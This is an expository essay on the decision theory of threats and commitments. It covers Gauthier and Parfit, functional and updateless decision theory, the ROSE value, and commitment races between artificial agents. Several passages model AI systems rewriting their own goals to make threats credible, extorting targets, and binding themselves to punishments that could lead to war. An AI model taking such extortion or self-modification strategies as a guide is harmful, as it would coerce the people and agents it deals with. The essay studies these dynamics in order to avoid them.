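David Gauthier thought Kavka's argument rested on a mistaken theory of rationality. In 1984 he had argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is also rational to carry out the acts the policy requires. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he gave the fullest case for linking the rationality of an act to the rationality of the plan behind it, and withdrew part of his earlier view.

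He used a puzzle of Kavka's. A wealthy scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink, since by morning drinking brings only a day's illness. So a rational person who knows this in advance can't form the intention, and doesn't get the million.

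Gauthier replied that a theory with this result has gone wrong, and thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". A sensible person would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube of toxin in his mouth if the scholar would accept that as proof of his intention. Deciding to drink achieves the same thing without the discomfort. Gauthier therefore proposed judging a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the opportunities it opens because others know about it.

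In his 1994 account, Gauthier held that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because the threatener in the extortion example gets −1 by punishing a refusal and would have had 0 if it had made no demand. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out such threats on the grounds that making them had been a good bet. He now thought this ignored what the agent had learned from the refusal, which was that it had lost the bet.

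Some threats pass the test if they belong to a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever competitors cut prices. In the extortion example, suppose a threatener collects 4 units from each of ten targets and then meets one refusal. It has 40 units before punishing and 39 afterwards. Both are better than the 0 it would have had without the policy, so Gauthier would count the punishment as rational. If the threatener lost 50 units each time it punished, it would need at least 13 payments, past or expected, to justify one punishment. Gauthier called a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy could earn, and concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one. The threat of suicidal nuclear retaliation seems to be an example.

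Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, but denied that this makes the act rational. His *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) returned to an example he had published in 1984 and credited to Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. In this state he can't be swayed by threats or call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

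While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, which means the crazy acts only do harm. On Gauthier's theory they are still rational, because they come from a disposition that the man benefits from having. Parfit found that very hard to believe.

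In Parfit's other example, the target refuses threats. You and I are alone on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. You keep threatening to explode a bomb to make me your slave, so I turn myself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that I should refuse and die. He later held that I should do so only if I still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made my life go better. Parfit replied with a version in which the disposition saved my life earlier and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under the revised theory, I should still refuse to give you the coconut.

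Gauthier's most direct argument was that one cannot accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy doesn't require the acts. A deterrent works because the agent is disposed to retaliate, and any punishment that follows is an unwelcome side effect. Gauthier could still say that an agent who thought retaliation irrational could not become disposed to retaliate, and so would do better to believe his theory. Parfit granted that the belief might be useful, but a useful belief can be false, as in Gauthier's own example of a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality.

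This seems right about what "rational" means. It also suits a software threatener, which may not need to believe that punishing is rational if it can edit the goal that leads to punishing. But Parfit held that it is rational to try to lose a disposition once it becomes disastrous, and this exposes a weakness in some rewrites. Suppose the threatener keeps its original goals and only adds a rule to punish refusals. After a refusal, those goals favour deleting the rule, which saves 1 unit. A target that foresees this will not pay.

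An agent that rewrites itself to make a threat credible has to change the goals by which it judges any further rewrites. Suppose the threatener now counts an unpunished refusal as a loss of 2, and punishing is a smaller loss. Deleting the new goal and letting the refusal pass would also count as a loss of 2, so it keeps the goal and punishes. It then prefers to punish, though its earlier self would have regretted the outcome. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) makes a general case for revising one's preferences when other agents' choices depend on them.

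### Becoming an agent that wants to punish

The threatener has to choose its new goal carefully. So far, it has rewritten itself to dislike leaving a refusal unpunished. It could instead rewrite itself to value each punishment of a refusal at 2 units. This would also make its threat credible, because punishing would bring it 2 − 1 = 1 and doing nothing would bring 0. But the new agent would rather be refused and punish than leave a target alone, so it would make demands even of targets it knows will refuse. Each time, the threatener would lose 1 and the target would lose 10 in the original units.

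A stronger taste for punishing is worse still. If punishing a refusal is worth more than 5 units to the agent, it would rather be refused than receive 4. Above 11, it would rather be refused than receive any amount the target would be willing to pay. If it enjoys punishing whether or not the target has refused, it will also punish targets who pay. A target would then lose 14 by paying and 10 by refusing, so nobody would pay.

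An aversion to unpunished refusals avoids these problems. Punishing still gives the agent a payoff of −1, so it has a reason to avoid targets that it knows will refuse. The aversion only has to be worth more than 1, the same as the penalty an external device would need to impose.

Even a well-chosen goal fails if the target doesn't know about it. A target that thinks it faces an ordinary threatener will refuse, and the rewritten threatener will then punish it at a loss. The same happens if the target has already committed itself to refusing. The rewrite is also useless if the target would lose less than 4 units from the punishment, perhaps because it doesn't value what the threatener can damage. A target might arrange this by adopting a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to attract threats.

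### Becoming an agent that ignores threats

A target can use the same method to resist. Suppose it rewrites itself so that giving in to a threat counts as an additional loss of 7. It then loses 11 by giving in and 10 by being punished, so it refuses even if the threatener has bound itself. Any aversion above 6 is enough, as with the penalty in an external device. The aversion deters a threatener that learns of it before committing itself. Gauthier suggested that a policy of resisting threats might be the rational response to a would-be threatener, in which case threats might be irrational among fully rational people.

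If the threatener has already bound itself, though, refusing only harms the target, which is the position of Parfit's islander. Parfit considered an exception for disasters, under which the agent ignores threats unless the harm would be very great. He noted Gauthier's answer that any such qualification might make the disposition less valuable to have. For example, if the threatener can choose the punishment, a target that ignores threats of up to 20 units of harm but gives in to larger ones will receive threats of 21.

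The agent must also decide what counts as a threat. Suppose it refuses threats but gives in to warnings, because a warner would punish refusal for its own reasons and so can't be deterred. A threatener can then rewrite itself to want to punish refusal, so that its threat becomes a warning and the target gives in. To prevent this, the target has to consider how the other agent came to have its goals. It should treat the demand as a threat if the other agent gave itself the wish to punish because targets would give in, but refusing deters nothing if that agent would have had the same wish anyway. Telling the two cases apart takes much more information than a single demand contains.

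Refusal will not deter some threateners. One that enjoys punishing refusals may even welcome it. Another may punish one target to intimidate others. If a public punishment costs the threatener 1 unit, it is worthwhile when it raises the chance of one further payment of 4 units by more than 25 percentage points. A target that can deter a threatener interested only in its own money may still be punished as an example to others.

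### Becoming an agent that threats cannot reach

An agent might also put itself out of reach, in Schelling's sense, by making itself unable to receive or understand threats. A program could delete the code that reads demands, or discard messages from strangers. The man who takes the drug in Parfit's example still hears the robber, but no threat can give him a motive to open the safe.

In the extortion example, an unreachable target doesn't pay, and a threatener that knows this makes no demand. The payoffs are therefore the same as for an agent that ignores threats, and becoming unreachable likewise fails if the threatener has already bound itself. But an unreachable agent never has to refuse a demand while knowing that payment would save it 6 units, so it doesn't need an aversion to paying strong enough to outweigh the punishment. Unreachability may also be easier to prove, because checking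 that a program has no channel for demands should be simpler than checking how a large neural network would respond to one.

An agent that makes itself unreachable to avoid threats also misses warnings. Suppose some of the demands sent to it are warnings from agents that will do 10 units of harm unless paid 4, whether or not it can hear them. An agent that can hear pays 4 to everyone, assuming the threateners have bound themselves to carry out their threats. An unreachable agent loses nothing to threateners that know about the change, but loses 10 for each warning it misses. It does better overall only if warnings make up less than 40 per cent of the demands. It also misses any useful offers sent through the same channel. Parfit's man avoids some of these losses because his drug soon wears off.

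Being unreachable does not protect an agent from someone who wants the harm itself, or who is using it to threaten a third party. A kidnapper may harm a hostage whose family has stopped answering the phone if he thinks other families will hear of it. A persistent threatener can also look for another channel, so the agent has to close every one that could carry a demand.

### What happens when others cannot see the change

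Economists have studied the same problem by letting preferences evolve. In their models, individuals act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. If opponents can see each other's preferences, evolution usually favours some departure from material self-interest, because it changes how opponents behave. If preferences are hidden and individuals meet at random, self-interest does best. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied a general version that also covers partial observation.

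The extortion example shows why preferences lose their advantage when they are hidden. Suppose some threateners have rewritten themselves to dislike leaving refusals unpunished, and targets can't tell which ones. If they make up less than 40 per cent of threateners, targets refuse everyone, and each rewritten threatener loses 1 by punishing while the others lose nothing. Above 40 per cent, targets pay everyone, and every threatener earns 4. The rewritten threateners do no better than the others in either case.

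Committing to refuse threats works less well for a target when the threatener can't tell which targets will refuse. Such a threatener profits from binding itself to carry out its threats as long as fewer than 80 per cent of targets refuse. Below that level, each refuser loses 10 and each payer loses 4. Above it, the threats stop, but payers benefit just as much as the refusers who stopped them.

Now suppose that rewrites are rare, and that the other side spots one in time with probability *s* and otherwise assumes there has been none. A rewritten threatener receives 4 if the target spots the change and loses 1 if not, so it expects 4*s* − (1 − *s*), which is positive if *s* is above 0.2. A rewritten target loses nothing if the threatener spots the change and 10 if not, so it expects to lose 10(1 − *s*), which is less than the 4 it would otherwise pay only if *s* is above 0.6. The target's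 rewrite must therefore be three times as likely to be spotted as the threatener's before it is worth making. Today's neural networks are so opaque that 0.6 may be hard to reach.

How players learn about each other's preferences matters, as well as how much they learn. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing its plan alone, can be evolutionarily unstable if players sometimes receive a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences, even if the signal is very rare. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, describes this result from Dekel and colleagues as surprising. It can happen when a few mutants behave like everyone else unless they recognise one another, in which case they cooperate on a better outcome. They gain on those occasions and lose nothing otherwise.

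Pardo found that the result changes if the signal reveals almost nothing about the opponent's preferences. Every strict equilibrium is then evolutionarily stable, however often the signal arrives. A mutant that acted on the signal would usually be facing an ordinary opponent, and the mistake would lower its payoff. If the same holds in threat games, an occasional full inspection of an agent's goals should do more to make a rewrite worthwhile than constant vague hints.

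### The cut-off date

When an agent rewrites itself, the change can influence only those who examine the agent afterwards. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, notes that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege their perspective at the time of decision. Gauthier complained of the "relentlessly forward-looking character" of such deliberation. An agent that weighs only the causal effects of its acts will keep this outlook when it rewrites itself, and the new version will treat people differently depending on when they got their information.

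Suppose a target first becomes able to rewrite itself at noon. One threatener copied the target's code at 11 a.m., used the copy to predict what the target would do, and committed itself to punishing a refusal. Another will examine the code at 1 p.m. before deciding whether to make a threat. The target compares three rules it could adopt by calculating its payoff under each rule against each threatener.

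| Rule adopted at noon | Threatener relying on the 11 o'clock copy | Threatener examining the code at 1 o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | −4 | −4 |
| Refuse everyone | −10 | 0 |
| Refuse only those who examine the code after noon | −4 | 0 |

The last rule does at least as well as the others against both threateners, so the target adopts it. Noon becomes a permanent cut-off in the target's code. The target will resist any threatener whose decision the rewrite could have influenced, and pay any threatener whose prediction was already complete.

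The calculation treats the earlier threatener's commitment as fixed. But the threatener bound itself because it could predict from the 11 o'clock copy that the target would adopt the last rule at noon and pay. If the target had been a program that would go on to refuse everyone, the threatener could have predicted this too and would have had no reason to bind itself, so the −10 in the table would have been 0. A causal reasoner leaves this out because nothing it does at noon can change what someone saw at 11. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, would take it into account.

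The rewritten target therefore remains exposed to anyone who has an old copy, which might include its developer, a thief or the keeper of a backup. An extortionist could use the 11 o'clock copy even years later, and would do best not to look at the current code, since the rewrite could deter a threatener that did. The target won't fix this later either, because a causal reasoner will see every later decision about that copy the same way. The threatener may also run the copy instead of reading it, which raises the separate question of whether the copy could rewrite itself during the run.

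The rule also requires the target to know when the other side got its information. A threatener that first saw the code at 1 o'clock can claim to have copied it at 11. If the target pays everyone who makes this claim without proof, everyone will make it, and the target loses 4 each time. If it refuses them all, false claimants have no reason to threaten it, but it loses 10 to each extortionist that really has an old copy. Refusing is better if extortionists with old copies make up less than 40 per cent of the agents that might threaten it. More people may acquire a copy the longer the target waits, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as soon as it can, even if it doesn't yet know whom it will be dealing with.

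## Refusing threats, and the race to commit first

An agent that considers only what its actions will cause gives in to any threatener that has already predicted its response, even after rewriting itself to refuse everyone else. Some decision theorists think this is a flaw in its reasoning, and that an agent that reasoned properly would refuse threats without rewriting itself first. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out a theory of how such an agent would reason.

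### The case for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares build on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. A causal reasoner sees that its choice can't change what the closed box holds, so it takes both boxes to gain the extra $1,000. But the predictor can foresee this and will almost always have left the closed box empty.

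An agent that follows functional decision theory asks what would be true if its decision procedure produced one answer or the other. The predictor has studied that same procedure, so its prediction would differ too. Yudkowsky and Soares do not suppose that the choice sends a signal back in time. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. They object that a causal reasoner imagines its act changing while the output of its own procedure stays fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum.

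"Functional Decision Theory" describes a blackmailer who holds information that would cost her and her target $1 million each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if the target would pay. Once it is running, a causal decision theorist pays, since $1,000 is less than $1 million. A functional decision theorist would refuse, and the blackmailer predicts this, so she never starts the program.

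The case for refusing blackmail requires a far more accurate predictor than the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because a refuser loses so much when the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay. Suppose a threatener binds itself whenever it predicts payment, and is right with probability *q* whichever policy the target follows. In the extortion example, where the target can pay 4 or lose 10, a target that refuses loses 10(1 − *q*) on average and one that pays loses 4*q*. Refusing is better only if *q* is above about 0.71. With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $1 million, *q* has to be above 0.999. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worthwhile if the predictor is right just over half the time.

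An updateless target reaches the same policy for a different reason. It follows the policy that looked best before any demand arrived, and refusing is the better policy if threateners can foresee it. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether such a refusal is rational once the threat has been made. Defenders of functional and updateless decision theory say it is.

Under both theories, an agent refuses threats to receive fewer of them, not out of pride. It therefore gives in when the other side would have acted the same way whatever it expected the agent to do.

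### How often the target has to refuse

A target does not have to refuse every time, since the threatener in the example gains nothing by binding itself once the chance of refusal reaches 0.8. More generally, if the threatener demands *d*, loses *c* by punishing, and faces refusal with probability *x*, its expected gain is *d*(1 − *x*) − *cx*, which reaches zero at *x* = *d*/(*d* + *c*). A target that refuses at this rate still suffers if the threatener binds itself anyway.

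| Demand | Threatener's loss from punishing | Refusal rate that removes the profit | Target's expected loss if it faces a bound threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 8.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 4 | 50 | 7.4% | 4.4 |

Occasional refusal is therefore a good defence against a threatener that would badly hurt itself by punishing. The target can give in more than nine times in ten, and such a threatener should still expect to lose by making the threat. Against a threatener that loses little by punishing, the target must refuse so often that it gains little by ever giving in.

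The target also has to stick to its random choice. Once it faces a bound threatener, paying would save it 6 units, so it has a reason to repeat the draw until the result is "pay". A threatener that expects this will ignore the 80 per cent chance of refusal. A program can solve this by showing that it draws only once and obeys the result.

The same method works for demands that are unfair but not extortionate. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 units or both get nothing, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer asks for 7, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/7, about 71 per cent. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this the "Fair Policy" and describes it as a common answer to the whole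 problem of bargaining between AI systems. Extortion is the special case in which the fair payment is zero. The responder should then accept rarely enough that the threatener expects no gain, which means at most 20 per cent of the time in the extortion example.

The Fair Policy works well when agents honestly disagree. If the proposer sincerely believes that it deserves 6, the responder rejects the offer only about one time in six, whereas a responder that rejected everything above 5 would lose the deal every time.

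### When refusal does not reach the threatener

Refusal can deter a threat only if the threatener's decision depends on it. If each side decides whether to bind itself without seeing what the other does, committing to refuse can't help the target, and it leaves the target 6 units worse off if the threatener is bound too. There is still an equilibrium in which the target is bound to refuse and the threatener leaves it alone, but even a tiny chance that the threatener binds itself by mistake would make the target prefer to stay unbound. Game theorists often discard equilibria that such small mistakes would upset. The equilibrium in which the threatener binds itself and the target pays still holds when such mistakes are possible.

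A defender of refusal can reply that capable agents will predict each other, so the threatener's decision will depend on the target's policy after all. But the threatener can use the same argument. An updateless threatener may reason that if its policy is to punish every refusal, whatever the target's policy, then targets that foresee this will give in. It therefore ignores the target's policy for the same reason that the target ignores the threat.

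DiGiovanni argues that two such agents are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each ignores information about the other's demand because using it would weaken its own bargaining position. Each takes the hard line if its priors, the beliefs it held before learning anything about this opponent, make the other side seem likely enough to yield. Nothing guarantees that the two agents' priors are compatible, so both may take the hard line. In the extortion example, a threatener that believes half of all targets refuse expects to gain 1.5 units by binding itself. A target that believes 90 per cent of threateners will foresee its refusal and stay away expects to lose 1 by refusing and 4 by paying. Both calculations are correct given the agents' beliefs, but if these two meet, the threatener ends at −1 and the target at −10.

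DiGiovanni finds one answer implausible, namely that highly capable agents will come to reason in the same way, so that each can treat its own choice of a fair policy as settling the other's choice too. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice first, and which shortcuts they take in calculations too large to finish. There is also no single best bargaining method for them to discover, because how well a method works depends on who else is bargaining, and agents with different histories will have met different opponents.

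DiGiovanni also doubts that competition will favour agents that follow functional or updateless theories. A causal reasoner can commit in advance to resist exploitation, and it gains as much from this as an updateless agent does from its policy, provided others see the commitment in time. On this view, agents are rewarded when others observe them and treat them well as a result, so an agent gets no such reward for refusing when nobody could have observed its policy. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Under some assumptions, one family of these methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

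Others must also believe that the agent is updateless. DiGiovanni expects it to be hard to convince them, because in most situations an agent does better by acting on what it has learned. A threatener may reasonably doubt that a target will ignore what it has learned when 10 units are at stake.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes the underlying difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that lets what it learns affect its later actions can respond well to more situations, but others can exploit this dependence. Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness doesn't mean being afraid of information. On his view, an updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant and knowledge can't harm it.

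Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but the agent still has to decide, from its prior, which facts may influence which acts. No single rule for this is right for every prior, so agents with different priors will choose different policies, and these may clash. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent will not regret learning that its opponent is committed, but not that the two agents' commitments will be compatible.

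In the same discussion, a commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent acts on everything it learns by calculation but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, but it will yield if it calculates that an opponent's program always takes a hard line. The commenter accepted this weakness in exchange for a simpler theory. Soto doubted that every other agent would refrain from exploiting it.

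### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them, and it can't do that from the payoffs alone. Suppose a repairer discovers a fault that will make the target lose 10 units and offers to fix it for 4. The target ends at −4 if it pays and at −10 if it doesn't, as with the extortionist, but refusing the repairer would be foolish.

The two cases differ in what the target would get if the other agent didn't exist, which we can call the baseline. Without the extortionist, the target would get 0, which is better than either of the options it has now. Without the repairer, it would get −10, so paying leaves it 6 better off. A threat puts the target below the baseline if it refuses, while an offer lets it end up above the baseline.

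Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. Suppose a seller values an item at 1, a buyer values it at 10, and the seller commits to accepting no price below 9. If the buyer offers 8, the seller would rather take the money than lose the sale, so its refusal has the structure of one of Schelling's threats. Stuart Armstrong ran into this problem when discussing definitions of blackmail on the internet forum LessWrong. The seller meets one natural definition, under which a party blackmails another if it commits that, unless the other complies, it will do something it would otherwise not want to do, and the other would prefer that there had been no commitment.

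Using the seller's absence as the baseline would separate the two, because a buyer who pays 9 still gains 1 and one who walks away is no worse off than before. But then the buyer's policy gives it no protection against sellers who commit to take nearly all the gains. Alternatively, the baseline could be what the seller would have done if it had bargained without committing itself. If buyer and seller would then have split the difference at 5.5, the seller is extorting another 3.5. A buyer that refuses all such demands will lose purchases that would have benefited it.

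An extortionist can also tamper with the baseline by secretly causing a fault and then offering to repair it. To catch this, the target has to use a baseline from before the other agent interfered, but it may not know the history.

Another approach is to look for a rule for dividing gains that does not reward the power to do harm. Many bargaining rules do reward it, including some that seem fair. Suppose the two agents in the extortion example agree to split equally whatever they save by avoiding punishment. Punishment would leave the threatener at −1 and the target at −10, so avoiding it saves 11 units in total and each agent gets 5.5. The threatener ends at +4.5, which is more than the 4 units it demanded, and the target ends at −4.5.

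In September 2022 a writer using the name Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value in a post titled "Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost" (listed on the LessWrong topic page *Values handshakes*). Diffractor tested it on games where each player also has a button that destroys some of the other's payoff. Adding the buttons leaves the ROSE value unchanged, however powerful they are and even if only one player's button works. Under such a rule, the extortionist would gain nothing from its ability to punish.

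The result can seem odd for ordinary trade. If a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away, withholding it would destroy something the customer values and gain the baker nothing, much like pressing one of the buttons. The ROSE price is therefore about a cent, too little for a baker to live on. The natural remedy is to agree on a price before baking, when the baker can still save the ingredients and labour. So this method also depends on choosing the right starting point.

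Diffractor acknowledged that some conditional threats still work against ROSE and began looking for a stronger rule. Even a perfect rule would bind only the agents that adopted it. Others could still do harm, but they could no longer gain by threatening agents that follow the rule.

### The commitment race

An agent may know exactly which demands it would refuse and still bind itself to that policy too early. Kokotajlo's account of the commitment race begins with agents he calls consequentialists, using the word narrowly for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care how a situation arose, even if someone created their present options by behaving badly. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation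 to protect.

If two such agents meet, each wants to be the first mover, which again doesn't depend on who acts earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other by observing it, reading its code or just thinking about what it is likely to do. An agent can therefore become the second mover by thinking for too long, even before either agent has acted.

This creates pressure to commit before thinking. An agent that reflects on game theory for another hour may find a better policy, but it may also learn that its opponent has already committed, and it will then choose in response to that commitment. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so consequentialists have a strong incentive to do it early. Agents that hurry fix their policies when they know least, and may do so without knowing about each other.

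Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two artificial general intelligences that both mean to be reasonable. Each thinks for a while about commitment races, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the threshold at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

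Reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose 12 units are available. Agent A can use all of them and agent B can use at most 6, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 6 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, so A receives 8 of its possible 12 and B receives 4 of its possible 6.

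If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A claims 8 and B claims 6. The claims exceed the supply by 2 units, and each agent sees the other as a bully. If they swapped standards, A would claim 6 and B 4, leaving 2 units unclaimed. Both standards treat the parties symmetrically and have respectable arguments for them. War follows because each agent has bound itself to a standard and to severe punishment for anyone who exceeds it. A softer response would prevent most of the damage. If A proposes an 8–4 split and B rejects it with a probability proportional to its unfairness, B accepts almost three times in four.

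Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may foresee this problem and still hurry to commit. He compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or let the pot grow. Both would gain by waiting, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

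Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks this gives limited comfort, because an AI system may be able to make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and others may find the commitment easier to believe. The system may also be harder to retaliate against. Concern for reputation may restrain it less if a single threat can win enough, or if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents that prey on the weak. And people do threaten and fight one another, especially where no government prevents it.

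Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he'd had no way to bind himself to anything. He presents the race as a possible danger rather than the likely outcome, and says he isn't certain it is a big problem.

Economists had already shown that bargainers can reach deadlock without making a mistake. In 1982 Vincent Crawford built a theory of disagreement on Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to commit oneself. Bargainers try to commit to demands without knowing whether the commitments will hold. A simplified version shows why they risk deadlock. Two agents will share 10 units equally unless one of them commits to taking 8. Each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *s*. If only one succeeds, the other accepts the remaining 2 units. If both succeed, neither gets anything.

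When *s* is below 0.6, each agent does better by making the attempt, whatever the other does. At *s* = 0.5, both try, and they end in deadlock a quarter of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 3.75 units, compared with 5 if neither had tried. Above 0.6, an agent does better not to try if it expects the other to. The game then resembles Chicken, and in the symmetric equilibrium both agents randomise and reach deadlock 36 per cent of the time.

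Crawford's theory explains deadlock even among agents that know the rules, the payoffs and the odds. Kokotajlo's agents know less, and may commit themselves, perhaps permanently, before they have thought of the other side's standard of fairness. More knowledge could prevent some of their wars, but it would not change the incentive to commit in Crawford's theory.

### Could more capable agents avoid the race?

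*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. An agent can keep an opponent's commitment from influencing it by not looking at that commitment until it has chosen its own. Its main deadline is then the moment it chooses to look. It must also keep its reasoning simple enough for others to work out what it has committed to.

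Both sides may still commit to incompatible demands, so the proposal makes the punishment depend on the size of the conflict. Suppose each agent commits to take 51 per cent of a pie and to destroy whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment reduces the other side's share, which increases the punishment in return, until each side holds 47 per cent. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie but avoid a war.

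The second part of the punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent facing this opponent would keep 49 per cent whether it demanded 51 or 70, so it might as well demand 70 in case the opponent was timid. With the second part, an agent that demands 70 and punishes by the same formula ends with 28 per cent. Its more moderate opponent ends with only 9, however, and so bears much of the loss from the other's greed. Larger conflicts are also much more destructive. If both demand 60 per cent, each keeps 20, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The scheme therefore relies on each side guessing the other's demand fairly closely, as the post predicts superintelligent agents will.

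Confidence in the solution fell considerably within days of publication. A note added on 13 April put the estimated chance that it worked at only 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to commit to. A note on 16 April described a "potentially fatal flaw" involving opponents that have turned themselves into "a rock with an ultimatum", which makes one fixed demand and can't negotiate.

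Suppose an agent refuses excessive demands, except from opponents that irrevocably committed to them before they could have known of the exception. The exception saves the agent from pointless fights. It also seems not to encourage such commitments, because it excludes anyone who committed in order to exploit it. Sensible agents would therefore adopt it. But then an agent that commits early, in ignorance of the exception, does best of all, and the race to commit first returns. This leaves the more modest claim that proportionate punishment can stop a small conflict from becoming a disaster.

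A commenter defended refusal on different grounds, arguing that it can influence the agent that decided to become a rock, even though it can't influence the rock itself. If most rocks were once greedy agents that have hidden their origins, other agents will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them, and becoming a rock will stop being profitable. This applies the usual argument for refusal to an earlier decision, and it too works only if the agent making that decision could foresee the response.

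Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure, which DiGiovanni examines, for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each agent starts from the outcome it considers fair and lists a series of fallbacks, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If the fair outcome gives 100 to each, the next might give the agent 98 and the other 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. The two work down their lists until they meet. They lose a little value this way, but neither gains by overstating what it considers fair.

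DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works once both sides have agreed to use it, but doubts whether they will agree. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, bargaining with a well-intentioned one, Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a serious fight. It also expects Friendly to ask for more once the procedure has made disagreement safe, so it refuses to use the procedure. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose.

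*Open-minded updatelessness*, a proposal posted in July 2023, aims to let an agent keep the benefits of early commitment without being bound by what it didn't know at the time. In DiGiovanni's description, the agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, while still ignoring information that would only weaken its bargaining position. If agent A in the 12-unit example had never heard of the Nash solution, it could take that solution into account once it learned of it. DiGiovanni agrees that this would prevent foolish commitments that result from overlooking something. It does not help when both agents understand the situation and each deliberately ignores the other's demand.

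Soto likewise sees the proposal as a way to choose sensible partial commitments that does not remove the trade-off. A defender answered that the theory itself can recommend that an agent stop being open if it has specific reasons to think others will punish its openness. Without such reasons, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that openness will harm the agent.

The 12-unit example shows what such a reason might be. If A is open to B's standard while B is closed to A's, they settle at 6 each, which is 2 units less than A would get under its own standard. If only B is open, A gets 8 and B gets 4. If both are open, they might settle at 7 for A and 5 for B, and if both are closed, they fight. Each does best by being closed while the other is open, so choosing how open to be is itself a game of Chicken. But two agents that bind themselves to stay open do much better than two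 that don't, and 2 units is a small loss compared with the loss from a fight.

Greater intelligence doesn't clearly make this easier. Soto distinguishes tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that get harder as the player improves, such as beating a copy of oneself. He puts reliable agreement among superintelligences in the second group, because better reasoners will find better ways both to coordinate and to take a little more than their share. DiGiovanni expects that capable agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. But he objects to treating that outcome as assured, because an agent with unusual values or priors may still find it worthwhile to gamble on aggressive demands.

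## Surrogate goals and other ways to make threats harmless

Refusal policies and standards of fairness are attempts to change which agent gives way. It may be easier to reduce the damage when neither gives way instead. In the extortion example, the target loses 10 units if it refuses and the threatener punishes it. If this happened just as often as before, but the punishment no longer hurt anything the target valued, the target would be better off and the threatener would be no worse off.

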